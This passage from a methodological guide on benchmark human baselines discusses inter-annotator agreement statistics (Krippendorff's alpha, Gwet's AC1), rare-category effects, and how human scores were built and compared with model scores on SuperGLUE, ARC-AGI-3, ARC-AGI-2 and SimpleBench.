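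The annotators' average accuracy could still lie anywhere from 0% to 98.5%, because their 194 shared answers might all be right or all be wrong. It cannot exceed 98.5% because at least one annotator must be wrong on each of the six disagreements.

In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, Krippendorff treats agreement between independent coders as weaker evidence than agreement with a trusted standard. He recommends it anyway because most studies of texts have no such standard. A benchmark with a sound answer key has one, so its makers have no reason to report only alpha.

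### Shared mistakes and wrong keys

If the annotators agree on all 200 questions but are both wrong on 20, alpha is 1 and accuracy is 90%. This could happen on a medical test if 20 questions depend on a treatment guideline that changed last year and both annotators learned the old one. Adding a third annotator from the same graduating class would leave alpha at 1. The researchers would find the mistakes by marking the answers against a key that follows the new guideline, or by asking somebody who trained recently.

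The error can also be in the key. If its makers used the old guideline and the annotators know the new one, alpha is again 1 and accuracy is again 90%, but now the researchers should correct 20 answers in the key. Because both figures are the same in either case, somebody has to read the 20 questions and look up the guideline to find out which side is wrong.

That comparison is impossible if the annotators' shared answers become the key, because both annotators would then score 100% even if those answers were wrong. Their agreement is still useful to the benchmark's makers as evidence that similar people converge on the same answers, but it doesn't show that those answers are correct. A team that can get authoritative answers to only 30 randomly chosen questions should still get them. If 20 of the 200 shared answers are wrong, the sample will include at least one of them about 97% of the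 time.

### Whether the items measure the intended ability

Annotators can agree almost perfectly because a task is mechanical. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* gives the example of counting a keyword. Anyone can repeat the count, but it may have little to do with the idea the researchers want to measure. A reading test has the same weakness if the correct option always repeats a phrase from the passage. Two annotators could find every answer by matching words, and alpha would be close to 1. To check, researchers can write a simple program that picks the option sharing the most words with the passage. If the program scores nearly as well as the annotators, the test probably doesn't require much understanding.

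Efforts to raise alpha can make a measure less valid. When coders disagree, content analysts usually narrow the instructions until the coders agree. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023) object in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* that some disagreements reflect the text rather than a coder's mistake. A text may give too little information to settle its meaning, it may carry several meanings at once, or two categories may fit it equally well. For example, a politician may write a deliberately vague sentence to please two audiences. If the instructions say "when in doubt, answer no", annotators will agree about that sentence more often, but the data will show a clear "no" where the text was unclear.

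This objection matters little for arithmetic, where a question with two defensible answers is faulty, but it does matter for benchmarks about sarcasm, persuasion or offence. Researchers who need a rule for doubtful cases can ask annotators to flag each item on which they used it. If the annotators flagged a quarter of the items, a good part of their agreement comes from the rule.

### Whether other people would agree

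Alpha is meant to show whether others could repeat the annotation procedure, but it does so only if the annotators are reasonably representative of those people. Krippendorff asks for coders whose qualifications are common enough that others could freely replace them, and for enough coders to cover the range of people who will use the data. He warns that two coders may be too few.

A confidence interval can include some of this uncertainty. Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, analysed an example in which four observers sorted 12 items into five categories, with an alpha of 0.74. Treating only the items as a sample gave a 95% interval from 0.42 to 1. Treating the observers as a sample too lowered the bottom of the interval to 0.31. The extra width comes from applying the jackknife to observers instead of items. This can't be done with a single fixed pair of annotators, because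 removing one leaves no agreement to measure.

Even that wider interval applies only to people like those already tested. In *Observational Equivalence*, 165 crowdworkers labelled some of the same political texts as the three doctoral students who wrote the paper, and agreed with the students less than the students agreed with each other. Nobody could have predicted this gap from the students' alpha. Some of it may come from inattention and some from a different reading of the instructions.

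### How hard the task is

Alpha can be high even when a task is hard, though people often take a high value as a sign that the task was easy. Two experienced radiologists may agree about scans that a layperson can't read. Alpha is also high when a question has one tempting wrong answer and everybody chooses it. To measure difficulty, researchers need the accuracy of a specified group of people, and response times also help.

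A high overall alpha can also hide lower agreement on part of the test. Artstein warns that a single coefficient for a whole data set can mask differences between items and between annotators. Suppose all six disagreements in the 200-question example fell among the 20 hardest questions. Alpha for the whole test would still be 0.96, but alpha for those 20 would be only 0.61. The lower figure is more relevant if the best AI systems differ mainly on those questions.

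### How a study arrives at a high alpha

Careful people following clear instructions will produce a high alpha. So will several other arrangements, some of them harmless:

| Source of the agreement | Why the answers match | A check that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | Almost anyone would answer correctly | Compute alpha separately for items that a wider group often misses |
| Removal of disputed items | Only the matches are left | Compute alpha on the original set and count the removed items |
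| Copying or conferring | One person's answer appears twice | Compare wrong answers and submission times, then repeat a sample under supervision |
| Shared training | Both annotators learned rules that nobody wrote down | Give a newcomer the written instructions and nothing else |
| A shared chatbot | Both answers come from the same system | Put the items to popular chatbots and look for the same unusual mistakes |

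Easy items are acceptable in a test of basic skills. Removing disputed items is defensible if the researchers report it, as Baig and colleagues did for TASTE. Thorough training is good practice, but Krippendorff lists undocumented training among the causes of deceptively high agreement, along with coders who are close acquaintances and coders with an interest in the result.

Two annotators who use the same chatbot can go from poor agreement to agreement above any usual standard. Suppose each answers 200 four-option questions, gets 70% right, and makes mistakes independently of the other. Their answers match on about 52% of the questions, and alpha is about 0.36. Now suppose both take their answers to the same 150 questions from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time and gives them identical answers. They match on about 176 questions and alpha rises to 0.84, but their accuracy rises only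 from 70% to 77.5%.

The most useful single check is to have a new annotator from outside the group label the items under supervision, using only the written instructions. If this person agrees with each original annotator about as often as the original annotators agree with each other, then copying, chatbots and unwritten rules are all unlikely explanations for the high alpha. The check does not show whether the items were easy or whether disputed items were deleted. Researchers need the original set of items to find that out.

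### The cut-offs of 0.80 and 0.667

Researchers commonly follow a rule of thumb from Krippendorff's work: rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and distrust anything lower. Since alpha compares observed disagreement with chance, 0.80 means that annotators disagreed one fifth as often as shuffled answers would, and 0.667 means one third as often. The number of disagreements this allows on 200 items depends heavily on how the answers are distributed:

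| Distribution of answers | Disagreements at 0.80 | Disagreements at 0.667 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four equally common options | 30 | 50 |
| Yes and no, equally common | 20 | 33 |
| Yes and no, with 5% yes | 4 | 6 |

Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits* traces the figure of 0.80 to a remark about content analysis in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook. Content analysts often looked for a correlation between two hand-coded variables, such as a newspaper's politics and the tone of its articles. Krippendorff observed that these correlations were usually not statistically significant when reliability was below 0.8. Random coding mistakes weaken the measured correlation, so analysts with unreliable data would usually miss a real relationship. His argument assumed that the disagreements were random, and he advised analysts to look for patterns in them.

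Reidsma and Carletta tested what happens when the disagreements do have a pattern. They generated 3,000 artificial items, each with a true label and a feature that helped to predict it. They corrupted the labels to imitate human coders, trained a small neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000. When the simulated coders made random mistakes, the network's measured accuracy was lower than its real accuracy, because it was sometimes right where the coders were wrong. When the coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, so testing it against their labels could overstate its accuracy. With a very strong relationship between feature and label, this inflation appeared only when Cohen's kappa was below about 0.55. With a moderate or strong relationship, it appeared at values of kappa that researchers commonly tolerate, and with a weak one it could appear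 even above 0.8. Using alpha instead of kappa made little difference.

The same thing can happen to a benchmark whose answer key comes from human labels. If the annotators share a habit, a model that has picked it up scores higher, and even an alpha of 0.85 doesn't rule this out. Reading the disagreements as well as counting them is a partial remedy. If two annotators disagree on 30 yes-or-no items and the same person said yes on 27 of them, they probably have different thresholds for a yes, and clearer instructions may help. An even split looks more like ordinary slips. But the disagreements won't reveal a habit that both annotators share to the same degree.

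Other authorities recommend different cut-offs. Baden and colleagues describe a range from a kappa of just over 0.4 to Krippendorff's 0.8, with 0.67 as a widespread compromise, and note that Krippendorff himself accepted different standards for different purposes. They also cite simulations in which fairly weak reliability was enough for large samples, while small samples with subtle patterns needed much higher reliability. The cut-offs are conventions, and 0.79 is not meaningfully worse than 0.81, especially when the confidence interval covers both.

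The cut-offs for alpha are even less suitable as a pass mark for a human baseline. If the answer key is sound, a low alpha does not invalidate the average score, because people with different knowledge will miss different questions. The cut-offs are more suitable when the annotators' labels will serve as the answer key.

### Rare categories

Suppose two annotators check 100 chatbot answers for dangerous advice. They both mark the same two answers as dangerous, disagree about two others, and both mark the remaining 96 as safe. They agree on 98% of the answers, but alpha is only 0.66. If the answers had been split evenly between dangerous and safe, the same 98% agreement would have given an alpha of 0.96.

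Now change one of the disputed labels, so that both annotators call that answer safe. Raw agreement moves from 98% to 99%, and alpha from 0.66 to 0.80. A single label has carried the study from just below the lower cut-off to the edge of the upper one. (If they had both called it dangerous, alpha would have been 0.85.)

Alpha moves this much because, when one category is rare, alpha is roughly the share of that category's labels that the other annotator matched. The two annotators originally used "dangerous" six times in total, and four of those labels had a match (0.67). After the change, four of five had a match (0.80). The 96 safe answers hardly affect the result.

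With so few dangerous answers, the first alpha is nearly useless as an estimate. About 13% of bootstrap samples would contain neither of the answers that both annotators called dangerous, and about 13% would contain neither of the disputed ones, so the 95% interval runs from slightly below 0 to 1. At three dangerous answers per hundred, the researchers would need to label about 1,700 random answers to find 50 dangerous ones. They could find them faster by choosing answers that look suspicious, but that would change the mix of answers, and therefore alpha, so they would have to report how they chose the sample.

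### Fourteen studies with the same three coders

In *Observational Equivalence*, the three doctoral students repeated yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 published political science studies, with 100 texts from each. They worked from written instructions without training or discussion. In four of the studies, raw agreement was above 85% but alpha was below 0.45. The table shows those four and two others for comparison. The last two columns are approximations calculated from the published agreement and alpha.

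| What the coders looked for | Raw agreement | Alpha | Share of the rarer label | How often a second coder matched it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Negative campaigning | 98.7% | 0.87 | 5% | 88% |
| Fiscal policy | 88.0% | 0.73 | 34% | 82% |
| Climate security | 87.3% | 0.43 | 13% | 50% |
| Western dysfunction | 88.7% | 0.39 | 10% | 45% |
| Fund allocation | 85.3% | 0.38 | 14% | 46% |
| Commercial issues | 90.0% | 0.37 | 9% | 42% |

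"Fiscal policy" and "Western dysfunction" have almost the same raw agreement, but alpha is nearly twice as high for fiscal policy. When one coder found Western dysfunction in a text, another coder agreed less than half the time. Each coder would therefore produce a quite different list of such texts, despite the 88.7% raw agreement.

The paper attributes the low alphas partly to the rarity of positive labels and notes that changing a single label can shift alpha dramatically when there are only 100 texts. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because negative campaigning has the rarest label in the table and the highest alpha. A single mistake can't explain the low values either, since changing any one label in the "commercial issues" data would move alpha by at most about 0.07. The coders disagreed about which texts belonged in the rare category, and more training might have helped.

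### Gwet's objection and Krippendorff's reply

Many statisticians find it paradoxical that two people can agree on 98% of items and still receive a mediocre coefficient. According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), such complaints about kappa and alpha have increased since 2013. Gwet blames the correction for chance. Alpha's correction treats all the answers as if annotators had drawn them at random from the observed mix of labels, although at most a small share are likely to be guesses. When 97% of the labels are "safe", the expected chance agreement is about 94%, so annotators can exceed it by only about 6 percentage points.

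Gwet's alternative, AC1, has the form

AC1 = (p<sub>a</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>),

where p<sub>a</sub> is the raw agreement. The chance agreement is

p<sub>e</sub> = [1/(q − 1)] Σ<sub>k</sub> π<sub>k</sub>(1 − π<sub>k</sub>),

where q is the number of categories and π<sub>k</sub> is the share of answers in category *k*. This is largest when all the categories are equally common, as they would be if everyone guessed, and it shrinks as one category takes over.

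Feng and Zhao (2016) explain the reasoning for two categories in *Do Not Force Agreement*. Chance agreement, p<sub>e</sub>, is the probability that two guessers match (1/2) multiplied by an estimate of how likely an annotator is to guess (4π(1 − π), where π is the share of either category). For the 100 chatbot answers, π is 0.03 and p<sub>e</sub> is 0.058. AC1 is 0.98 and rises only to 0.99 when one disputed label changes.

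AC1 and alpha are nearly equal when answers are evenly spread over the categories. Both are 0.96 for the options chosen in the 200-question example. When the same answers are marked right or wrong, AC1 is 0.97 and alpha is 0.56. Quarfoot and Levine (2016) used simulations in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?* to argue for AC2, the weighted version of AC1, when items are unevenly spread over the categories.

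According to Feng and Zhao, Krippendorff replied that reliability is about whether researchers can rely on the data, and does not depend on how easy the coders found the work. Data with almost no variation contain too little information to show that the coders could tell the categories apart, and he proposed a way to measure whether a dataset contains enough.

He also denied that AC1 corrects for chance, except when the two categories are evenly split. With two categories, AC1's chance agreement equals the expected *disagreement* in alpha, apart from a small-sample adjustment. Both are about 0.058 for the chatbot answers. Expected disagreement equals expected agreement only when each is one half, which requires an even split.

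Feng and Zhao answer that data can have high agreement and a low alpha even when they meet Krippendorff's own test for sufficient information. They also cite an experiment and a simulation in which alpha's estimate of chance agreement fell as the task became harder, which they consider backwards because people guess more on hard tasks. In their view, alpha's correction measures how unevenly the categories are used and has little to do with guessing.

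They are right that an annotator who calls 97% of answers safe may have read every one with care rather than guessed. But AC1 can be high even when annotators have no shared ability to find the rare cases. In the earlier bird photograph example, the two annotators never spotted the same bird, and alpha is about −0.02 but AC1 is 0.96, so alpha is the more useful measure when the goal is to find the birds.

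If the researchers only want to know how often two people give the same label, raw agreement measures this directly, and AC1 adds little to it when one category dominates. For the chatbot answers, the clearest report would give the counts (two labelled dangerous by both people, 96 labelled safe by both, and two disputed) next to alpha and its interval.

### What a low alpha can mean

Unclear instructions are one cause of a low alpha, and researchers can often fix them. In *Observational Equivalence*, the research team rewrote the instructions for one of the 14 studies, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. When the team labelled the same 100 texts again, alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity, because they had written the new rules and seen the texts before. But most of the recent language models they tested, which had no such familiarity,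 also agreed with the coders more under the new instructions. This suggests that the new wording helped.

Ambiguous items are another cause. In the seven studies with the higher alphas, 13 language models matched one coder's label on about 89% of the texts where the other two coders agreed, and on about 66% where those two disagreed. The texts that people disagreed about were also harder for the models, so carelessness by one coder probably doesn't explain most of the disagreements. Better annotators would probably still disagree about these texts unless the instructions changed.

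A low alpha can have several causes at once. In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) asked three annotators per question to rank chatbot responses by how manipulative they were, and alpha was 0.23. They attribute the low alpha to both the subtlety of manipulation and the lopsided answers, since annotators judged the response written to manipulate as worse than the ordinary one in 77% of the ratings on the categories the study kept.

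A rough calculation suggests that the lopsidedness explains only part of the low alpha. In a choice between two responses with a 77–23 split, an alpha of 0.23 means raters agree about 73% of the time. The same raw agreement with an even split would give an alpha of about 0.45, which is still low. (The actual task involved ranking three responses, so these figures are only a guide.) Eshuijs and colleagues therefore rely on the overall direction of the ratings rather than the verdict for any single question, which is reasonable for data like these.

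### One rater and the average of nine

A published reliability figure may describe one person's ratings or the average of several people's, and readers can easily confuse the two.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people score 300 responses from a small language model on a scale from 0 to 100. The correlation between two raters averaged 0.967 and ranged from 0.939 to 0.990. The intraclass correlation, in a version that describes the average of all nine, was 0.996. Applying the formula from the PainterBench example to a single-rater reliability of 0.967 gives

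9 × 0.967 / (1 + 8 × 0.967) = 0.996.

So the two figures describe the reliability of the same ratings, one for a single rater and the other for the average of nine. Both are very high in this study, so the distinction makes little practical difference here, but it matters much more when raters agree less. If a single rater's reliability were 0.5, the average of nine raters would have a reliability of 0.90, and a reader who saw only the 0.90 might wrongly conclude that one rater would be enough.

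Correlations also ignore constant differences between raters. If one rater always gives 20 points more than another, their correlation is still 1. Tiwari's intraclass correlation counts such differences as disagreement. Its value of 0.996 implies a single-rater figure of about 0.965, so the nine raters evidently used the scale in much the same way. Such close agreement is unusual on a 100-point scale, and the study would be worth repeating with raters who have no connection to the first nine.

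Tiwari also had two small language models score each response three times. One, LLaMA-3-8B, gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses. Yet its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the human average and were about 23 points too high on average. Krippendorff calls this kind of self-consistency stability and ranks it as weaker evidence than agreement between independent coders. Averaging the model's three scores did not reduce the 23-point error, because each score contained it. Similarly, averaging ratings from more people cancels out individual quirks but does not reduce a bias they all share.

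## Turning the answers into a human score

Marking the saved answers against the key gives researchers a grid of right and wrong answers, which they must reduce to a number to compare with a model's score. Suppose five people answer the same ten questions. In the grid below, 1 is a right answer and 0 is a wrong one.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Q9 | Q10 | Total |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|---:|
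| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Dev | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Ewa | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| People right | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 35 |

Each of these summaries could appear in a paper as "human performance":

| Summary | Score | Model score to set beside it |
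|---|---:|---|
| Median person | 60% | One attempt at each question |
| Mean person | 70% | One attempt at each question, averaged over several runs |
| Majority vote | 80% | The model's most common answer in five attempts |
| Best person | 90% | The best of five complete runs |
| At least two people right | 100% | Share of questions the model gets right at least twice in five attempts |

A model that gets 75% on a single attempt scores above the mean person but below the majority vote, so someone could use the same 50 answers to argue either that it beats humans or that it doesn't.

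The mean is the expected score of one person picked at random from the group, so it is the right comparison for a model's average score on single attempts. Comparing the model with the median shows whether it beats at least half of the people. The median is lower than the mean here because Ana's and Ben's high scores pull the mean up.

A majority vote removes mistakes that only a minority make. The 80% figure applies if a question needs three right answers out of five. On a test with four options, two right answers can also win if the three wrong ones are all different, so the vote could score up to 100% on this grid. The best person's score partly reflects luck, because researchers pick that person after seeing the results. That score tends to rise with the number of people tested, as does the share of questions that at least two people solve, which can never fall when another person joins.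 Both figures are therefore hard to interpret without the size of the group.

The choice matters just as much for models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on elementary tasks grouped into families of four related prompts. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts and 100% on a measure that allows retries, but they averaged 85.8% on one that requires consistent success across repeated attempts and related prompts. Requiring all five people in the grid to be right would similarly cut the human score to 20%.

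Five attempts by one model are not equivalent to answers from five people. The attempts come from the same training and tend to repeat the same misunderstandings, so a vote among them mostly removes random slips. People differ more from one another, but one person can't make five independent attempts at a question because they would remember it.

### Votes and averages on SuperGLUE

SuperGLUE, a set of ten English language-understanding tasks from 2019, is an early example of researchers mixing these summaries. By 2023 the best systems outscored the human baseline on six of the ten tasks. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines how the benchmark's makers and their predecessors obtained the human scores.

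| Task | People's answers | Summary | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Word in Context | Four sets of 100 items, partly overlapping | Average of individual scores | Not stated |
| Recognizing Textual Entailment | 500 items | Majority of five | $17 |
| Multi-Sentence Reading Comprehension | 166 items | Majority of four | Not stated |
| Six other tasks | 100 items each | Majority of five | $23.75 |

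On Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, people averaged 80.0% and the best system scored 77.7%. If five people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. Real people share some mistakes, so voting would help less than this, but the human lead would probably have been wider under majority voting, the rule used for most of the other tasks.

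The small samples also made some of the gaps uncertain. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people scored 89.0% on 100 items, about 3% of the test, while the best system scored 92.4% on the full test. The choice of those 100 items alone gives the human score a margin of error of about six points, which is larger than the 3.4-point gap.

Training and pay also varied. For the six tasks in the last row, crowdworkers practised on 30 items and only those who scored at or above the median could continue, so the baseline describes the better half of the applicants. For ReCoRD, a reading task, researchers paid an average of $3.60 an hour, and Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain part of the machines' lead on it. Selection and voting raise the human score and careless work lowers it, but nobody can tell from the published totals which effect was larger. The review concluded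 that the evidence supported neither a claim of superhuman performance nor its opposite. It recommended that researchers publish each person's answers so that others could summarise them differently.

### ARC-AGI-3 and "100% solvable"

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. The games, which the foundation calls environments, come without instructions, so a player has to discover the controls, rules and goal, then finish a series of increasingly hard levels.

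ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid about $130, plus $5 for every game solved. The staff didn't mention ARC Prize or AI. Participants saw each game only once, because ARC Prize wanted to measure how people learn something new. They could restart the level they were on, but they couldn't replay a finished level or return to a game later. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives a higher count of 486 participants, who tried 414 candidate games.

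The foundation's central claim is that humans can solve 100% of the games. A game counts as solved only when a player finishes every level, and at least two people had to solve a game for it to enter the benchmark. The foundation has published the results for 25 public games, five of which appear here with the total:

| Game | Plays | Solves | Share solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
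| cd82 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| ls20 | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| All 25 public games | 342 | 145 | 42% |

People solved the game in 42% of the 342 plays. One game, lp85, accounts for 54 of those plays, but giving every game equal weight raises the figure only slightly, to 45%. Just six of the 25 games (24%) were solved by more than half of the people who played them.

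All these figures are compatible with "100% solvable", which means that every game was solved by at least two people. The solvers differ from game to game, and the data do not show anyone solving all 25. The figure is also 100% because the foundation revised or dropped any game that fell short. If only one person in ten can solve a game and ten people try it, there is about a 26% chance that at least two will succeed, so a few very hard games could have passed.

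Many players who failed came close, which the 42% success rate doesn't show. On bp35, for example, four people finished eight of the nine levels. The technical report also excludes sessions in which people rushed through the games, and does not count a play of 30 actions or fewer as an attempt. Both rules would tend to raise the success rate. The public games are deliberately easier than the 110 private ones, on which the foundation tests models, so an average participant would probably solve fewer than 42% of the private games.

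### From the second-best player to the median

Models do not receive a score for the share of games they solve. Under the scoring rules that ARC Prize publishes, a model's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes. If *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the model's number of actions, the score is

(h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

A model that matches the baseline gets 100% for the level, one that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and an unfinished level scores 0%. Later levels carry more weight. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels finished, so a model that completes four levels out of five gets at most 66.7%. The total score is the average across all games.

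At first, *h* was the action count of the second-best person on each level. The foundation then found at least one level where an unlucky early choice made the lowest count impossible to reach. It changed the baseline to the median player's count, and raised the maximum score per level from 100% to 115% so that one weak level would not spoil the score of an otherwise efficient game.

Suppose six people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 36, 45 and 60 actions. The old baseline is 24. With an even number of players, the foundation uses the slower of the middle two, so the new baseline is 36. A model that takes 36 actions would have scored 44% under the old rule and scores 100% under the new one. Across the scores the foundation had collected, the two changes together added only about half a percentage point.

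The "median player" is the median of those who finished the level, which on a hard level excludes most people. Only two of 14 players finished the last level of bp35, so the baseline for that level is the slower of the two. When two or three people finish a level, the baseline is the second-best player under both the old rule and the new one. This happened on the last level of five of the 25 public games, and the last level carries the most weight.

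### The dispute over the score

At launch in March 2026, the foundation contrasted a human score of 100% with model scores below 1%. Critics objected that the two numbers measure different things. The 100% is the share of games that at least two people solved, while the models' scores measure their efficiency relative to successful players. Critics also disliked the squaring, which makes a slow but successful model look like a failure.

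The first objection is correct. The published results allow a rough estimate of what an average person would score on the models' scale. For the five public games with exactly ten plays, the foundation lists how many levels each player finished. Even if every player had matched the baseline's efficiency, the limit on scores for unfinished games would have kept their average to 67%. That figure is probably too high for an average person across the whole public set, because people solved these five games in 56% of attempts, compared with 42% for the full set.

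The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, which is too low for squaring to explain. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, so any level it finishes scores at least (1/5)², or 4%. A model that finished every level as slowly as the rules allow would score 4% overall, so Claude Opus 4.6 must have failed most of the levels.

The foundation defends the metric by saying it wants to measure how efficiently a system learns, so trying actions at random until something works should earn little credit. The technical report notes that robotics researchers already score navigation by path length as well as success. That aim is reasonable, but a human average on the same scale would be a better comparison for the models' scores than the 100%.

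Critics also complained about the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The foundation at first allowed no special harness, because one built for these games could supply the strategy that the test is supposed to measure. On a variant of one public game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

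OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) raised a different problem: a model's score can depend on the harness used to test it. OpenAI's own harness preserved the model's reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. Neither setting is specific to these games. No leading model had got past the first level of cd82 in the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with these settings. A person also remembers why they made the previous move, so OpenAI's setup is arguably closer to the human test.

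The foundation now reports two setups. In the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, it can use its developer's features to keep its reasoning.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---:|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
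| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The July score is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the November scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 reached 100% with the Provider Adapter.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists a score for each of six levels of reasoning effort, and the headline figures are the highest of the six. Using the highest score makes little difference with the Provider Adapter, where scores range from 96.7% to 99.9%, but it makes a large difference with the Standard harness, where they range from 17.5% to 62.7%.

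With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. The baseline includes only people who finished the level, so it represents the typical successful player, who is harder to beat than the typical participant. The foundation accepts that the model has passed human efficiency on this benchmark but does not regard the result as proof of artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals that much of the real world lacks.

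### ARC-AGI-2

The previous benchmark in the series, ARC-AGI-2, has the same kind of human figure. Its puzzles show a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. The foundation tested more than 400 untrained people and kept puzzles that at least two of them had solved, which is why the human score is listed as "100%" beside the models' scores. The average participant solved only about half of the puzzles in the set used to test models.

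Models passed that average some time ago. The winning entry in the foundation's 2025 competition scored 24%, but in the December 2026 results four teams cleared the 85% needed for the grand prize, and Faisal reports a top score of 91.25%. The commercial model GPT-6.2 has reached 95.8%, which is far above the average participant's score but below 100%, a score no single person is known to have achieved.

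### Nine people on SimpleBench

SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, with more than 200 questions and six options each. Its human baseline is 83.7%, the average score of nine people. In November 2025 the best model on SimpleBench's leaderboard scored 76.4%. According to a later version of the introduction on SimpleBench's website, people outperformed every model tested, the best of which, a Claude Fable model, scored 81.9%.

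That claim is out of date. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page from a browser company that recorded the leaderboard in September 2026, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%. The model and human scores are both averages, taken over five runs for each model and over people for the human score. But nine people are too few to support a claim in either direction.

Suppose the nine individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is plausible for a mixed group. The standard error of their average is then 10/√9, or 3.3 points. A 95% interval extends 2.31 standard errors, or 7.7 points, on either side of the average, so it runs from 76% to about 91%. The 2.31 comes from the *t* distribution, which accounts for estimating the spread from only nine people. The scores of the leading models of November 2025 and September 2026 both fall inside this interval.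 The researchers would need about 100 people to narrow the margin to two points.

Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* calls the baseline provisional and notes that the nine people answered only some of the questions. According to Tabbit, each answered 25 of the 204 questions, for a total of 225 answers. That is enough to cover each question once with 21 left over, so almost no question has a second answer to compare, and neither a majority vote nor a useful estimate of agreement is possible.

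Each person answered only 25 questions, so scores would differ even if everyone were equally able. With an average of 83.7%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about seven points. The leaderboard's "highest human score" of 95.4% is therefore partly due to an easy draw of questions. One person's score on 25 questions would also be a multiple of 4%, so the 95.4% must come from a different number of questions or from some adjustment.

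### Resampling people and items together

Treating the 225 answers as independent observations would shrink the margin from 7.7 points to about 4.8, but this is misleading because one person's answers tend to be correlated. Someone who falls for one trick question is likely to fall for others. Collecting more answers from the same nine people would shrink the calculated margin further without providing any information about how other people would score.

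The questions are a sample too. Suppose nine people all answer the same 50 questions, their scores again have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the share of people who get a question right has a standard deviation of 25 points across questions. The choice of people contributes a standard error of 3.3 points and the choice of questions contributes 25/√50, or 3.5. Together they give

√(3.3² + 3.5²) = 4.9 points,

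and a 95% interval of roughly 10 points either way. Resampling only the people would give about 6, and resampling only the questions about 7.

The bootstrap for alpha resampled whole items and kept the annotators fixed. If a human score is meant to apply to other people and other questions, researchers can resample both people and questions with replacement, so that anyone drawn twice counts twice. They then average the scores for the answers that the sampled people gave to the sampled questions.

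To compare people with a model, researchers should use the same drawn questions for both and record the gap between their scores for each draw. A draw with many hard questions usually lowers both scores, so the gap varies less than either score alone. If the claim concerns only the exact questions in the benchmark, researchers can keep the questions fixed and draw only people.

The bootstrap gives too narrow a margin when there are very few people. For the nine SimpleBench scores, it would give a margin of about six points instead of the *t* interval's 7.7, so the *t* interval is safer.

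With two people, neither method is useful. In the 200-question example, the annotators' average accuracy was 96.5%. If one of them made all six mistakes they did not share, their scores were 98% and 95%, and the *t* interval extends 19 percentage points either side of the average. If they made three each, both scored 96.5% and the interval has zero width. The researchers can report the two scores, but they need more people to put a margin of error on how a third would score.

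## Whether human agreement limits what a model can score

Models have passed the human average on several benchmarks, but many researchers have treated agreement between people as a limit that no model could pass. The intuition is that if two careful annotators agree on only 82% of items, the rest must be matters of taste or chance, which a model can't settle any better, so no model could score above 82%. *Counting on Consensus* describes this as a long-held assumption that AI judges now challenge.

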